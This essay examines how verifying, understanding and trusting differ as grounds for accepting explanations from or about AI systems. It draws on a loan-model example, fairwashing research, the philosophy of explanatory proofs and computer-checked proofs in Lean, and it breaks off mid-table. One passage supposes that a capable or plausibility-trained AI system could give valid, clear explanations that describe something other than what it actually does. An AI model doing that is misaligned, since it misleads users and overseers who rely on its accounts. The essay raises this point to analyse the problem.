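# Verifying, understanding and trusting: three standards for accepting AI explanations

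## Three standards for accepting an explanation

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce explanations as well as answers. A system that solves a mathematical problem may give a proof, and a chatbot that recommends a treatment may give its reasons. Researchers also write explanations of the systems themselves, such as descriptions of what happens inside a system when it answers a question. Here, "explanation" means any account of what is true and why.

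A person can accept an explanation on three grounds: its steps are correct, they grasp why its conclusion holds, or they have good reason to think it describes the system actually in use, so that they can act on it. These are the standards of verifying, understanding and trusting. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the others, but people often miss this because the three tend to be met together in everyday life. An argument that is clear and free of mistakes, for example, feels reliable. A method that secures one standard can therefore easily be mistaken for a method that secures all three.

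People want explanations of AI systems largely because of how these systems are made. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, and the connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training sets the weights by changing them a little at a time so that the network does better on a large stock of examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text piece by piece, which also enables it to write text. No one writes down the rule that the finished network follows. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Engineers who can read every weight may still not know how the network does its task.

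### A loan model and a false explanation that fits

Suppose a lender uses a model that takes in three facts about each applicant: whether they have a high income, whether they have debts, and whether their postcode is on a certain list. A loan officer gets a one-line explanation saying that the model approves applicants with high incomes and no debts. The model actually ignores income and approves applicants with no debts and a listed postcode. In the records the lender has tested, the applicants with high incomes are exactly the ones with listed postcodes, so predictions based on the explanation have all been correct.

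Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible combinations. Four of them include debts, and there both rules refuse. The other four look like this:

| Applicant without debts | In the tested records? | Explanation predicts | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, listed postcode | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| High income, unlisted postcode | No | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, listed postcode | No | Refuse | Approve |
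| Low income, unlisted postcode | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |

The two rules differ on two of the eight combinations, and neither of those two occurs in the records. A million more records of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match every output of a model and still rest on the wrong features. Their proof uses two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, while the explanation is that it outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The explanation therefore always matches the model's output, but it doesn't reveal that the model uses x₂, even if x₂ is a feature the model should not use.

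Now let the loan officer draw a conclusion from what she has heard: "so the model approves nobody with debts".

### Verifying

Verifying an explanation means checking that each step follows from the premises and steps before it. Logicians call this property validity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. One of the encyclopedia's examples is valid despite its false premises. If toasters are golden and golden things travel in time, then toasters travel in time.

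The officer's inference is also valid, as long as "if" in the explanation means "if and only if". Otherwise, the explanation describes one way to get approved, and there may be others, perhaps including one for people with debts, so the conclusion does not follow. A single gap like this is enough to fail the standard, even if the conclusion is true.

On a strict reading, the inference passes. But it is unsound, because its premise is false of the model. Its conclusion is still correct, since the real rule does refuse everyone with debts. The officer could not find the mistake by rechecking her reasoning, because the mistake is in the premise.

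### Understanding

Understanding is a different standard because it concerns why the conclusion holds. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that it requires grasping the right explanation as well as having it. Philosophers disagree about what grasping is, but many of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) tie it to abilities. For Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt, someone who grasps how things fit together can apply the knowledge to new cases and draw new inferences. Stephen Grimm stresses the ability to anticipate how changing one part of a structure will alter the others. Alison Hills points out that a person can take someone's word for why a conclusion holds with only a dim sense of how the reason supports it.

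One can therefore test understanding by asking the reader to summarise the explanation, adapt it to a changed case or predict something from it. The loan officer would do well because she can put the rule in her own words and say what would happen if the lender dropped the condition about debts. A colleague who could recite the rule but couldn't say what would happen without that condition would fail.

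People's feeling that they understand something is poor evidence of whether they do. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

Many philosophers would hesitate to say that the officer understands the model at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jaegwon Kim's contrast between two views of understanding, on which a person grasps either connections among her beliefs or connections in the world. On the first view, the officer understands the model. On the second, she has grasped why a rule of that sort shuts out debtors, but is mistaken about why this model turns away people who owe nothing. It is cleaner to say that she understands the explanation, and to use a separate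 term for understanding the model.

### Relevance, and what makes trust warranted

An explanation is relevant if it is true of the system or question at issue, and not only of some model or restatement of it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, usually use the term faithfulness, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps. The loan explanation is behaviourally faithful on the tested records, but it isn't explanatorily faithful on any record, because it cites income, which the model does not use.

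The explanation is still useful for some purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a strictly faithful interpretation is a "unicorn", since any simplification loses something, and that researchers should ask how faithful an interpretation is and for which inputs. The ideal gas law, for example, is useful even though it treats molecules as if they did not attract one another. But physicists know roughly where the gas law breaks down, while the loan officer does not know where her explanation does. Her explanation gives the right answer about whether someone with debts will get a loan, but the wrong answer about whether people's chances depend on where they live.

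Trusting an explanation means being prepared to act on it when dealing with the real system. That trust is warranted only if there are grounds to think the explanation is relevant. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) describes trust in a model as trusting it to keep a specific "contract" while accepting the risk that it won't. The trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it, so that changing the ability would change the trust. A user won over by a polished interface would be just as confident if the model's predictions got worse, so that user's trust is unwarranted even when the model happens to be good.

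Suppose the lender replaced the model with one that really did go by income and debts. The tested records would look the same, and the loan officer would be just as confident in the explanation. Her confidence is unwarranted because it does not depend on whether the explanation is true. Her belief that debtors get refused is better warranted, because the records would have looked different if the model generally approved debtors. She can act on that belief, but she should not act on the explanation by, for example, promising a loan to a debt-free high earner regardless of address.

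Lakkaraju and Bastani measured how far people's trust in a model can drift from the grounds for it. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. All three explanations matched the model's predictions on more than 97% of cases held back for testing. The students were asked whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it. Among those who saw the actual model, 9.1% said yes. Among those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and brought in earlier jail terms and missed court dates, 88% said yes, compared with 10% of those whose explanation included all four features. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large and every group was judging the same model. The gap appeared even though the researchers had warned participants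 that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

Any of the standards can be met while the others fail, as three more scenes from the lender's office illustrate.

| Standard met | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying | A program checks every line of an enormous derivation about a copy of the loan model that contains an out-of-date postcode list. | No one can say why the conclusion holds, and the lender no longer uses that list. |
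| Understanding | A trainee sees from a rough sketch why a rule demanding high income and no debts would exclude debtors. | No one has checked the steps, and the lender's model follows a different rule. |
| Warranted trust | An auditor with a strong record inspects the model and reports that it approves only listed postcodes. The officer relies on the report. | The officer has no steps to check and no idea why postcodes matter. |

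### One's own tests and other people's word

The auditor's report gives the officer grounds for trust through testimony, which means accepting something on the word of another person, institution or machine. She could instead have gathered evidence herself, as *Trust in AI* (2022) describes. A person decides what behaviour she wants to rely on, collects evidence about how the model behaves, and estimates how likely it is to do what she wants. According to the paper's subtitle, this kind of interaction is necessary and sufficient for trust, and interpretability is neither.

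"Sufficient" looks too strong given the loan model. As Jacovi and Miller observe, trust based on tests is trust in the testing, and the tested cases have to resemble the ones that will come up later. The lender's records do not resemble a case in which a high earner moves to an unlisted postcode. One invented application from a debt-free high earner at an unlisted address would expose the flaw in the explanation. But someone has to think of that test, and it is much harder to know which case to invent for a system with thousands of inputs instead of three.

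With testimony, the officer no longer needs the right test, but she does need grounds to think the auditor competent and honest. Jacovi and Miller class this as a question about trust between people. Testimony might also come from a machine. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that users may take the fluent assertions of AI systems as something close to testimony. A reader can also treat an explanation as testimony without meaning to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast believing a model's claim because of the content of an explanation with believing it because the model has usually been right. Someone who cannot follow a careful argument but accepts its conclusion because the system has a good record has done the second.

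### When the explainer is more capable, or gains from being believed

When the reader knows as much as the explainer, she can often find gaps like the one in the loan example. An officer who knew the lender's data as well as her informant did might notice that income and postcode always line up, and ask about a case where they don't. A reader who knows much less will not think to ask, so her approval is weak evidence of relevance. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and say that people cannot judge faithfulness at all by inspecting an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need one. Their judgement measures plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is. The problem is worse when the explainer gains from being believed, because there is usually more than one explanation to choose from. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis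 of AI Explanations*, note that the same decision can have many explanations, and that any explanation people can follow has to leave things out. This brings a risk of "fairwashing", where an explanation makes an unfair model look fair. The program behind the bail study produced such explanations by searching for rules that matched the model's predictions, left out the features the law students objected to and included the ones they liked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a mismatch of incentives between a reader who wants to know how the decision came about and a system that aims at plausibility and so works to persuade her. Training that rewards a system whenever people find its explanations convincing could produce the same result without any malice. A more capable system would presumably be better at finding such explanations, and could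 produce ones that are valid and clear but describe something other than what it does. In the bail study, it helped to let readers compare explanations. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six further participants explore various explanations of the same model, only one of them trusted it.

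## Why some proofs explain and others only convince

The loan officer's explanation was wrong because it described a rule that the lender's model did not follow. This is mostly not a danger in pure mathematics, because a correct proof of the theorem the reader asked about has no further system to misdescribe. But verifying a proof is still different from understanding it, since someone can check every step, be certain that the theorem is true, and still not know why.

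Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a theorem is true as well as that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Aristotle separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by extending one side and reasoning about the exterior angle this creates. Proclus, an ancient commentator on Euclid, objected that the angles would have the same sum even if nobody extended the side. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University said in Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that when a proof doesn't explain its result, mathematicians look for one that does, and that people win almost as much praise for reproving old theorems as for proving new ones.

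### Two proofs of the same sum

The first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. The first hundred, for example, add up to 100 × 101/2 = 5,050.

One proof uses mathematical induction, which establishes a claim for every positive whole number by showing that it holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any such number k, it also holds for k+1.

- For n = 1, the sum is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1.
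- Suppose the first k numbers add up to k(k+1)/2. Adding the next number gives k(k+1)/2 + (k+1), which equals (k+1)(k+2)/2. That is the formula with k+1 in place of k.

The other proof pairs the terms. Write the list forwards, and then backwards underneath:

| First | Second | Third | ... | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | n |
| n | n−1 | n−2 | ... | 1 |

Every column adds up to n+1, because each step to the right raises the top number by one and lowers the bottom number by one. There are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n+1), and each row adds up to half of that.

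Both proofs are correct, but the second seems to show where the formula comes from. The n+1 is the total of each column, the n is the number of columns, and we divide by 2 because the list appears twice. To start the inductive proof, we must already have the formula. The algebra then confirms that if the formula holds for k, it also holds for k+1, but it doesn't show how anyone found the formula.

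The difference shows up when the problem changes. Someone who has understood the pairing can use it to add 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19: five columns of 22 make 110, and half of that is 55. She can also see that the trick won't work for square numbers, because the gaps between them are unequal. In the first five squares, the outer pair adds up to 1 + 25 = 26, but the next pair adds up to 4 + 16 = 20. Induction handles both kinds of sum in the same way. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, uses it to prove the sum formula and then, by the same routine, that the first n squares add up to n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6. Those two proofs give a reader no sign that one sum is much simpler than the other.

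### A proof that is easy to check and hard to see through

Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For example, 13 = 9 + 4, 17 = 16 + 1 and 29 = 25 + 4. *On the word because in mathematics and elsewhere* (2023) gives "Because we can prove it" as its first answer to why this is true.

In 1990 the mathematician Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof. It uses triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals a given prime. For the prime 13, x must be 1 or 3, and the only triples are (1,1,3), (1,3,1) and (3,1,1).

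Swapping y and z in every triple exchanges the first two triples and leaves the third unchanged. At least one triple had to stay unchanged, because the swap pairs up the triples it changes, and three is an odd number. In the unchanged triple, y and z are equal, so 4yz is the square of 2y. That gives 13 = 3² + 2².

For 13 a reader can count the triples. To cover every prime of the form 4k+1, the proof needs some other reason why their number is always odd, and Zagier found one in a second way of pairing them:

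| If the triple has | replace it with |
|---|---|
| x less than y−z | (x+2z, z, y−x−z) |
| x between y−z and 2y | (2y−x, y, x−y+z) |
| x greater than 2y | (x−2y, x−y+z, y) |

For 13, this rule swaps (1,3,1) and (3,1,1) and leaves (1,1,3) unchanged. The general check takes four steps, each needing only school algebra.

1. The new triple satisfies the same equation. In the first row, for example, (x+2z)² + 4z(y−x−z) multiplies out to x² + 4yz.
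2. No triple falls between the rows. If x were equal to y−z, the prime would equal (y+z)², and if x were equal to 2y, it would equal 4y(y+z). Neither of those is prime.
3. Applying the rule twice brings back the original triple, so the rule does sort the triples into pairs.
4. Exactly one triple stays as it is. The first and third rows undo each other, so only the second can leave a triple unchanged, and only when x = y. The prime then equals x(x+4z), which forces x to be 1. The triple is (1,1,k).

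The triples form pairs with one left over, so their number is odd. Swapping y and z must therefore leave some triple unchanged, and that triple gives the two squares.

A patient reader can confirm all this without knowing why anyone would think of x² + 4yz, or where the three rows came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) chose the proof for this reason in *Beyond World Models*. According to earlier work they cite, many mathematicians verify it easily but struggle to understand it. They also quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

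A picture helps with the three rows. Each triple (x, y, z) can be drawn as a square of side x with four y-by-z rectangles arranged round it like the sails of a windmill, with a total area equal to the prime. For example, attaching one cell to each side of a three-by-three square, always at the same end as you go round, gives a shape of 13 cells. This shape can be divided into a square of side 3 and four single cells, which is (3,1,1), or into one central cell and four bars of three cells, which is (1,3,1). Zagier's rule switches between these two divisions. The triple (1,1,3) is a plus sign with arms three cells long, which can be divided in only one way. The algebra is unchanged, but the rule no longer looks arbitrary.

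### What might make a proof explanatory

Mark Steiner, whose 1978 paper began the modern debate, proposed that a proof explains a result by making it evident that the result depends on a characterising property of a mathematical object. A characterising property is one that singles out an object within a family of similar objects. A reader who puts a different object into the proof should be able to see the theorem fail, or see how it changes.

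*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes his example, a proof that no fraction a/b equals the square root of 2. If one did, a² would equal 2b². Any square contains the prime factor 2 an even number of times, so a² has an even number of 2s and 2b² has an odd number, which means they can't be equal. The same argument works for the square root of 3 by counting 3s. The contradiction disappears for the square root of 4, as it should, because that root is a whole number.

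The pairing proof does well by this standard, since a reader can see that everything depends on the equal gaps between the numbers. Zagier's proof is harder for Steiner to account for. Consider 21, which is 4 × 5 + 1 but is neither prime nor a sum of two squares. It has four triples: (1,1,5), (1,5,1), (3,1,3) and (3,3,1). Zagier's rule now leaves two of them unchanged, (1,1,5) and (3,3,1), because 21 = 3 × 7 allows x to be 3 as well as 1. The number of triples is therefore even, and the swap pairs them all off, so no sum of two squares appears. The proof thus changes with the object much as Steiner requires, but it still baffles readers. Steiner could reply that the dependence is there but hard to see. His account would then rest on what readers can see, yet *explanations of mathematical explanation*, a summary of his paper, reports that he rejected ease of visualising as a criterion because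 it was too subjective.

*Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) recounts two counterexamples that Resnik and Kushner offered to Steiner's account: one proof that meets his criterion without explaining anything, and another that fails it although it "ought to explain if any proof does". The second proof shows that a continuous curve running from below a line to above it must cross the line.

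Philip Kitcher thought of explanation as a feature of a whole body of knowledge. In a 1989 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that science advances understanding by deriving many facts "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". In his view, the best way to organise what we know is to derive the most conclusions with the fewest patterns, provided the patterns are strict enough to rule some derivations out.

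It's hard to see how Kitcher's account would favour the pairing proof over induction. Pairing is one pattern that covers every evenly spaced sum, but induction is also one pattern and covers far more. The account also conflicts with mathematical practice in the study of real closed fields, which are number systems that share the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers. Mathematicians can prove a statement for the real numbers and then use a general theorem to transfer it to all the other systems. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to include any such proof in his 1979 book. He wrote that outside the real numbers, these proofs may establish a result but "they do not explain it". When the philosophers Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu applied Kitcher's model to three methods of proof in this area, the results contradicted judgements from mathematical practice.

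Marc Lange starts from what people find striking about a theorem. In his view, if the striking feature is a symmetry, an explanatory proof derives it from a similar symmetry in the set-up, and if it is the simplicity of the result, the proof uses something similarly simple. For example, when an equation such as x² − 4x + 13 = 0 has real coefficients, its non-real solutions come in matching pairs, here 2 + 3i and 2 − 3i. Algebraic calculation can prove this, but for Lange the reason is that the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same if one replaces i with −i throughout, so whatever is true of one solution must be true of its mirror image. Otávio Bueno and a co-author object that it is unclear why this counts as a symmetry.

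Lange also concludes that if nothing about a result stands out, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. His account explains why people feel something is missing from Zagier's proof. The striking fact is that a prime is a sum of two squares if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but the proof uses that remainder only once, to ensure that k in the triple (1,1,k) is a whole number.

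### The dispute over induction

Philosophers disagreed for decades about whether proofs by induction explain. Kitcher wrote in 1975 that they do. James Robert Brown thought that the step from n to n+1 best characterises the whole numbers, and that this makes an inductive proof more explanatory than a diagram. Gila Hanna wrote that the inductive proof of the sum formula is acceptable but doesn't show why the formula holds. Lange complained that neither side offered much beyond intuition, and tried to settle the matter with the single assumption that explanations cannot be circular.

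His argument compares the usual proof with one that starts at 5. The formula holds for 5, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 5 × 6/2. The second proof keeps the same upward step and adds a downward one. If the first k numbers add up to k(k+1)/2, then taking away k leaves k(k−1)/2, which is the formula for k−1. Starting from 5, the two steps together prove the formula for every positive whole number.

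Suppose the usual proof is explanatory. Then the fact that the formula holds for 1 helps explain why it holds for every number, including 5. But the proof from 5 differs only in where it starts, so it must be explanatory too, and then the fact that the formula holds for 5 helps explain why it holds for 1. Lange rejects this circularity and concludes that neither proof explains, and that the same goes for nearly all proofs by induction.

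Baker (2010), in *Mathematical Induction And Explanation*, denies that the two proofs are on a par. The usual proof is minimal, while the proof from 5 also needs a downward step. On many theories of explanation, unnecessary material makes an explanation worse. If someone casts a spell on salt and it dissolves in water, a derivation that mentions the spell may be valid, but the spell is irrelevant to the result. Perhaps the downward step similarly makes the proof from 5 less explanatory. Baker presents this as a gap in Lange's argument and does not claim to have shown that inductive proofs explain.

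Miguel Hoeltje and two colleagues object to a different step in Lange's argument, the assumption that whatever explains a general truth also explains each instance of it. Lange defends this with an example from physics. If Coulomb's law explains the electric field at any distance from any charged wire, it also explains the field 5 cm from a particular wire. The assumption is less natural in arithmetic. Anyone who wonders why 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 is 15 can add up the numbers, and the general formula seems to hold partly because cases like this one do. Dougherty (2017) argues in *What inductive explanations could not be* that the two proofs are one explanation presented twice. If so, there are no rival explanations to form a circle.

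Lange also concedes that a philosopher who thinks the other whole numbers are built out of 1 could treat the usual starting point as special. His argument therefore depends on more than the ban on circular explanations, and it does not settle the dispute. But the case against the inductive proof of the sum formula doesn't depend on Lange's argument, because it is based on what a reader can do after reading each proof.

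### Understanding as something a reader can do

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician, treats understanding a proof as a set of abilities. Gupta and Pruthi apply three of them to Zagier's proof. A reader who understands it should be able to tell the key steps from the routine ones, explain why the steps were natural, and give an overview. The overview is that Zagier pairs off the same set of triples in two ways, and the key step is that the three-row rule leaves exactly one triple unpaired. Motivating the steps is harder, because little in the proof makes the choice of triples or the three-row rule look natural. Gupta and Pruthi use the example to argue against the idea that an AI model understands something if it can track how one state leads to the next. A model could track every line of Zagier's proof this way and have none of the three abilities.

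Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, quoted in a Boston Review essay, propose that understanding a proof means "rationally reconstructing" its "underlying plan". This comes close to what Poincaré wanted. A plan can be thought of as a goal broken down into smaller goals, each included for a reason. In the pairing proof, the goal is to find a total, the smaller goal is to regroup the numbers so that every group has the same total, and writing the list backwards achieves it.

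Both accounts are about understanding a proof, which differs from understanding why a theorem holds. The inductive proof has a clear plan, which is to check the first case and then check that each case leads to the next. A student could reconstruct the proof, name its key step and give a perfect overview without knowing why the formula contains n+1. Similarly, the loan officer understood the explanation but not the model. To find out whether the student understands the theorem, an examiner has to ask about the theorem itself, for instance by changing the list of numbers.

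### Whether "explanatory" only reports taste

All of this assumes that calling a proof "explanatory" expresses more than a preference. Resnik and Kushner doubted that any proof explains, if explaining means more than giving people information relevant to their interests. They added that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining. Mejía Ramos and others later examined research papers posted online between January and August 2009 and found that mathematicians do use such language, about half as often as physicists.

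If the judgement were only a matter of taste, mathematicians should disagree about it, and one study appeared to find that they do. Inglis and Aberdein showed 112 mathematicians, from doctoral students to senior academics, a short proof from a well-known collection of beautiful proofs. The proof shows that for any finite set of points that do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. Participants rated how well each of 20 adjectives described the proof, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Scores on all four varied widely. On aesthetics, 60.4% of participants rated the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% above it. Neither career stage nor field reliably predicted the scores.

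Inglis and Aberdein did not include "explanatory" among the 20 adjectives. They inferred disagreement about it from an earlier survey of 255 mathematicians, in which people tended to call a proof explanatory if they found it useful, precise and not intricate. But the published figures imply that the four scores, if treated as independent, account for only about a third of the variation in "explanatory". People could therefore disagree about all four and still largely agree about which proofs explain.

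Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked 38 research mathematicians, 16 at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, to compare nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each mathematician saw 20 random pairs of proofs and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the result holds. The researchers told them not to focus on how a particular audience might receive the proof. From the 760 choices, the researchers calculated a score for each proof. If two proofs score a and b, the probability under the model that a mathematician picks the first is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

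| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factorises, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Puts y + 1 in place of x | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that no other x satisfies the equation | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Same argument as Elementary, in more detail | −0.18 |
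| Taylor series | Expands the function as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

Agreement was high. When the researchers repeatedly split the Auckland group into random halves and scored the proofs separately for each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the two universities was 0.91. Averaging over eight or more people smooths out many individual differences, so these group figures leave room for personal taste. But two departments on opposite sides of the world would be unlikely to produce nearly the same ranking if judgements of explanation were only taste.

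Shared background is harder to rule out. Every participant knew how to solve such equations, and Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect less agreement about specialised proofs. The nine proofs were very simple, and all concerned one theorem. Even so, mathematicians could say which proof best explained the answer although the equation has no obvious striking feature, which is hard to reconcile with Lange's claim about such results. Many writers have held that proofs by contradiction do not explain and that pictures do, but these scores imply that a mathematician would choose this proof by contradiction over this picture as the better explanation about 94% of the time. One example of each is too few to overturn a general claim, but the result counts against relying on philosophers' intuitions.

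Elementary and Two-column contain the same argument, but the scores imply that mathematicians would prefer Elementary about 85% of the time. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in Two-column hindered expert readers. If so, the participants were judging how easily a reader could take in the proof, despite their instructions.

### In the proof or in the reader

Steiner holds that a proof explains because of its mathematical content, regardless of who reads it. D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, hold instead that a piece of mathematics is explanatory if it produces the right type of understanding. The examples here suggest that each view is partly right. Content matters because the inductive proof does not contain the reason for the n+1, and a better layout would not add it. But the same content can be clear to one reader and opaque to another,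 or opaque until someone draws the windmill. It therefore makes sense to call a proof explanatory for readers with a certain background, and to expect people who share that background to agree.

Only some of the accounts give a usable test of understanding. Kitcher's does not, because it compares whole bodies of knowledge and so can't be used to question a single reader. Lange's helps an examiner decide what needs explaining. Steiner's and Avigad's lead to questions that an examiner can mark, and Hamami and Morris's adds the question of what each step is for. An examiner could ask a reader of the pairing proof why the method fails for squares. She could ask a reader of Zagier's proof to predict, before calculating anything, what will go wrong with 21. A reader who has grasped that everything depends on a single leftover triple will look for a second one, while a reader who has only checked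 the algebra will probably have to work through the cases.

Such questions test the reader's understanding, but they are no substitute for checking the proof's steps, since a person might answer them all from a sketch with a serious gap in it. An examiner also can't replace them by asking readers whether they understood. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis gave undergraduates a proof and measured their understanding through self-ratings and two performance-based measures. The self-ratings were moderately associated with how beautiful the students found the proof, but the performance-based measures showed no comparable link.

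## Computer-checked proofs, from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

Some proofs have no reader for an examiner to question, because a computer did so much of the work that no one has gone through the whole proof. The first famous example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours.

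### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. If it had a region with only three neighbours, we could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region. The map would not need five colours, so it cannot have such a region.

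Appel and Haken extended this idea from single regions to clusters of regions, called configurations. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one configuration from a long list, and that each one on the list leads to the same kind of contradiction. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, puts the length of the list at nearly two thousand configurations. People devised the strategy, but they needed a computer to check them all.

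In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a proof in the usual sense. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. No one had checked the computer's part this way. People accepted that part because the program had produced the required result on a kind of machine they knew from experience to be reliable, much as physicists know that their instruments are. Tymoczko accepted the theorem, but concluded that doing so introduces something like an experiment into mathematics and makes the subject partly empirical.

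Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and isn't part of what makes something a proof. In his view, computers changed the means of checking but not the concept of proof. That still leaves Tymoczko's point about evidence, since anyone who relies on the machine seems to know the theorem partly through experience of machines. Tyler Burge took up this point in 1998, arguing that people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have some reason for doubt, and that this can extend to computers. A mathematician who accepts a colleague's lemma has to hear or read it, but her senses only give her access to the result and do not justify it. For Burge, knowledge gained from a computer proof could be independent of experience in the same way. This defence of testimony works only as long as there is no reason to doubt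 the source, and the mistakes often found in large programs are such a reason.

In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy reflected a continuing desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true or the proof correct. Haken had seen early on that more computer output would not satisfy that desire. Gamburd recounts that Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?"

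Georges Gonthier's work shows that confirming a proof is correct is quite separate from understanding why the theorem is true. In 2005 he completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, which checked both the human reasoning and the computer's case analysis. Mathematicians no longer had to trust a collection of special-purpose programs. But the formal proof still works through hundreds of configurations, so it hardly helps anyone understand why four colours are enough.

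### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Lean treats a statement as a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that every function receives the right type of input, much as a spreadsheet reports an error if someone tries to take the square root of a word.

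In Lean, the inductive proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n consists of a proof of the first case and a function that turns a proof for any number k into a proof for k+1. Lean's rule for induction combines them into a proof for every n. A small program called the kernel checks that the pieces fit together, in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote them, and whether or not anyone knows why the formula contains n+1.

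Most people who write formal proofs build on Mathlib rather than starting from bare logic. Mathlib is a shared library that by Hales's count has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Formal proofs were still very slow to write until recently. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI systems have made the work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days to generate and is 13 million lines long.

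### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value, and that thousands of published results assume it.

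On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, but no paper setting out the argument. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

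Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a post on his blog, Xena, about how to interpret such releases. The post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), consists of four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, particularly one that an AI system has written.

| Buzzard's question | One way to fail |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A definition includes zero when the theorem is about positive numbers. |
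| Does the code compile? | One of the files contains a step that Lean rejects. |
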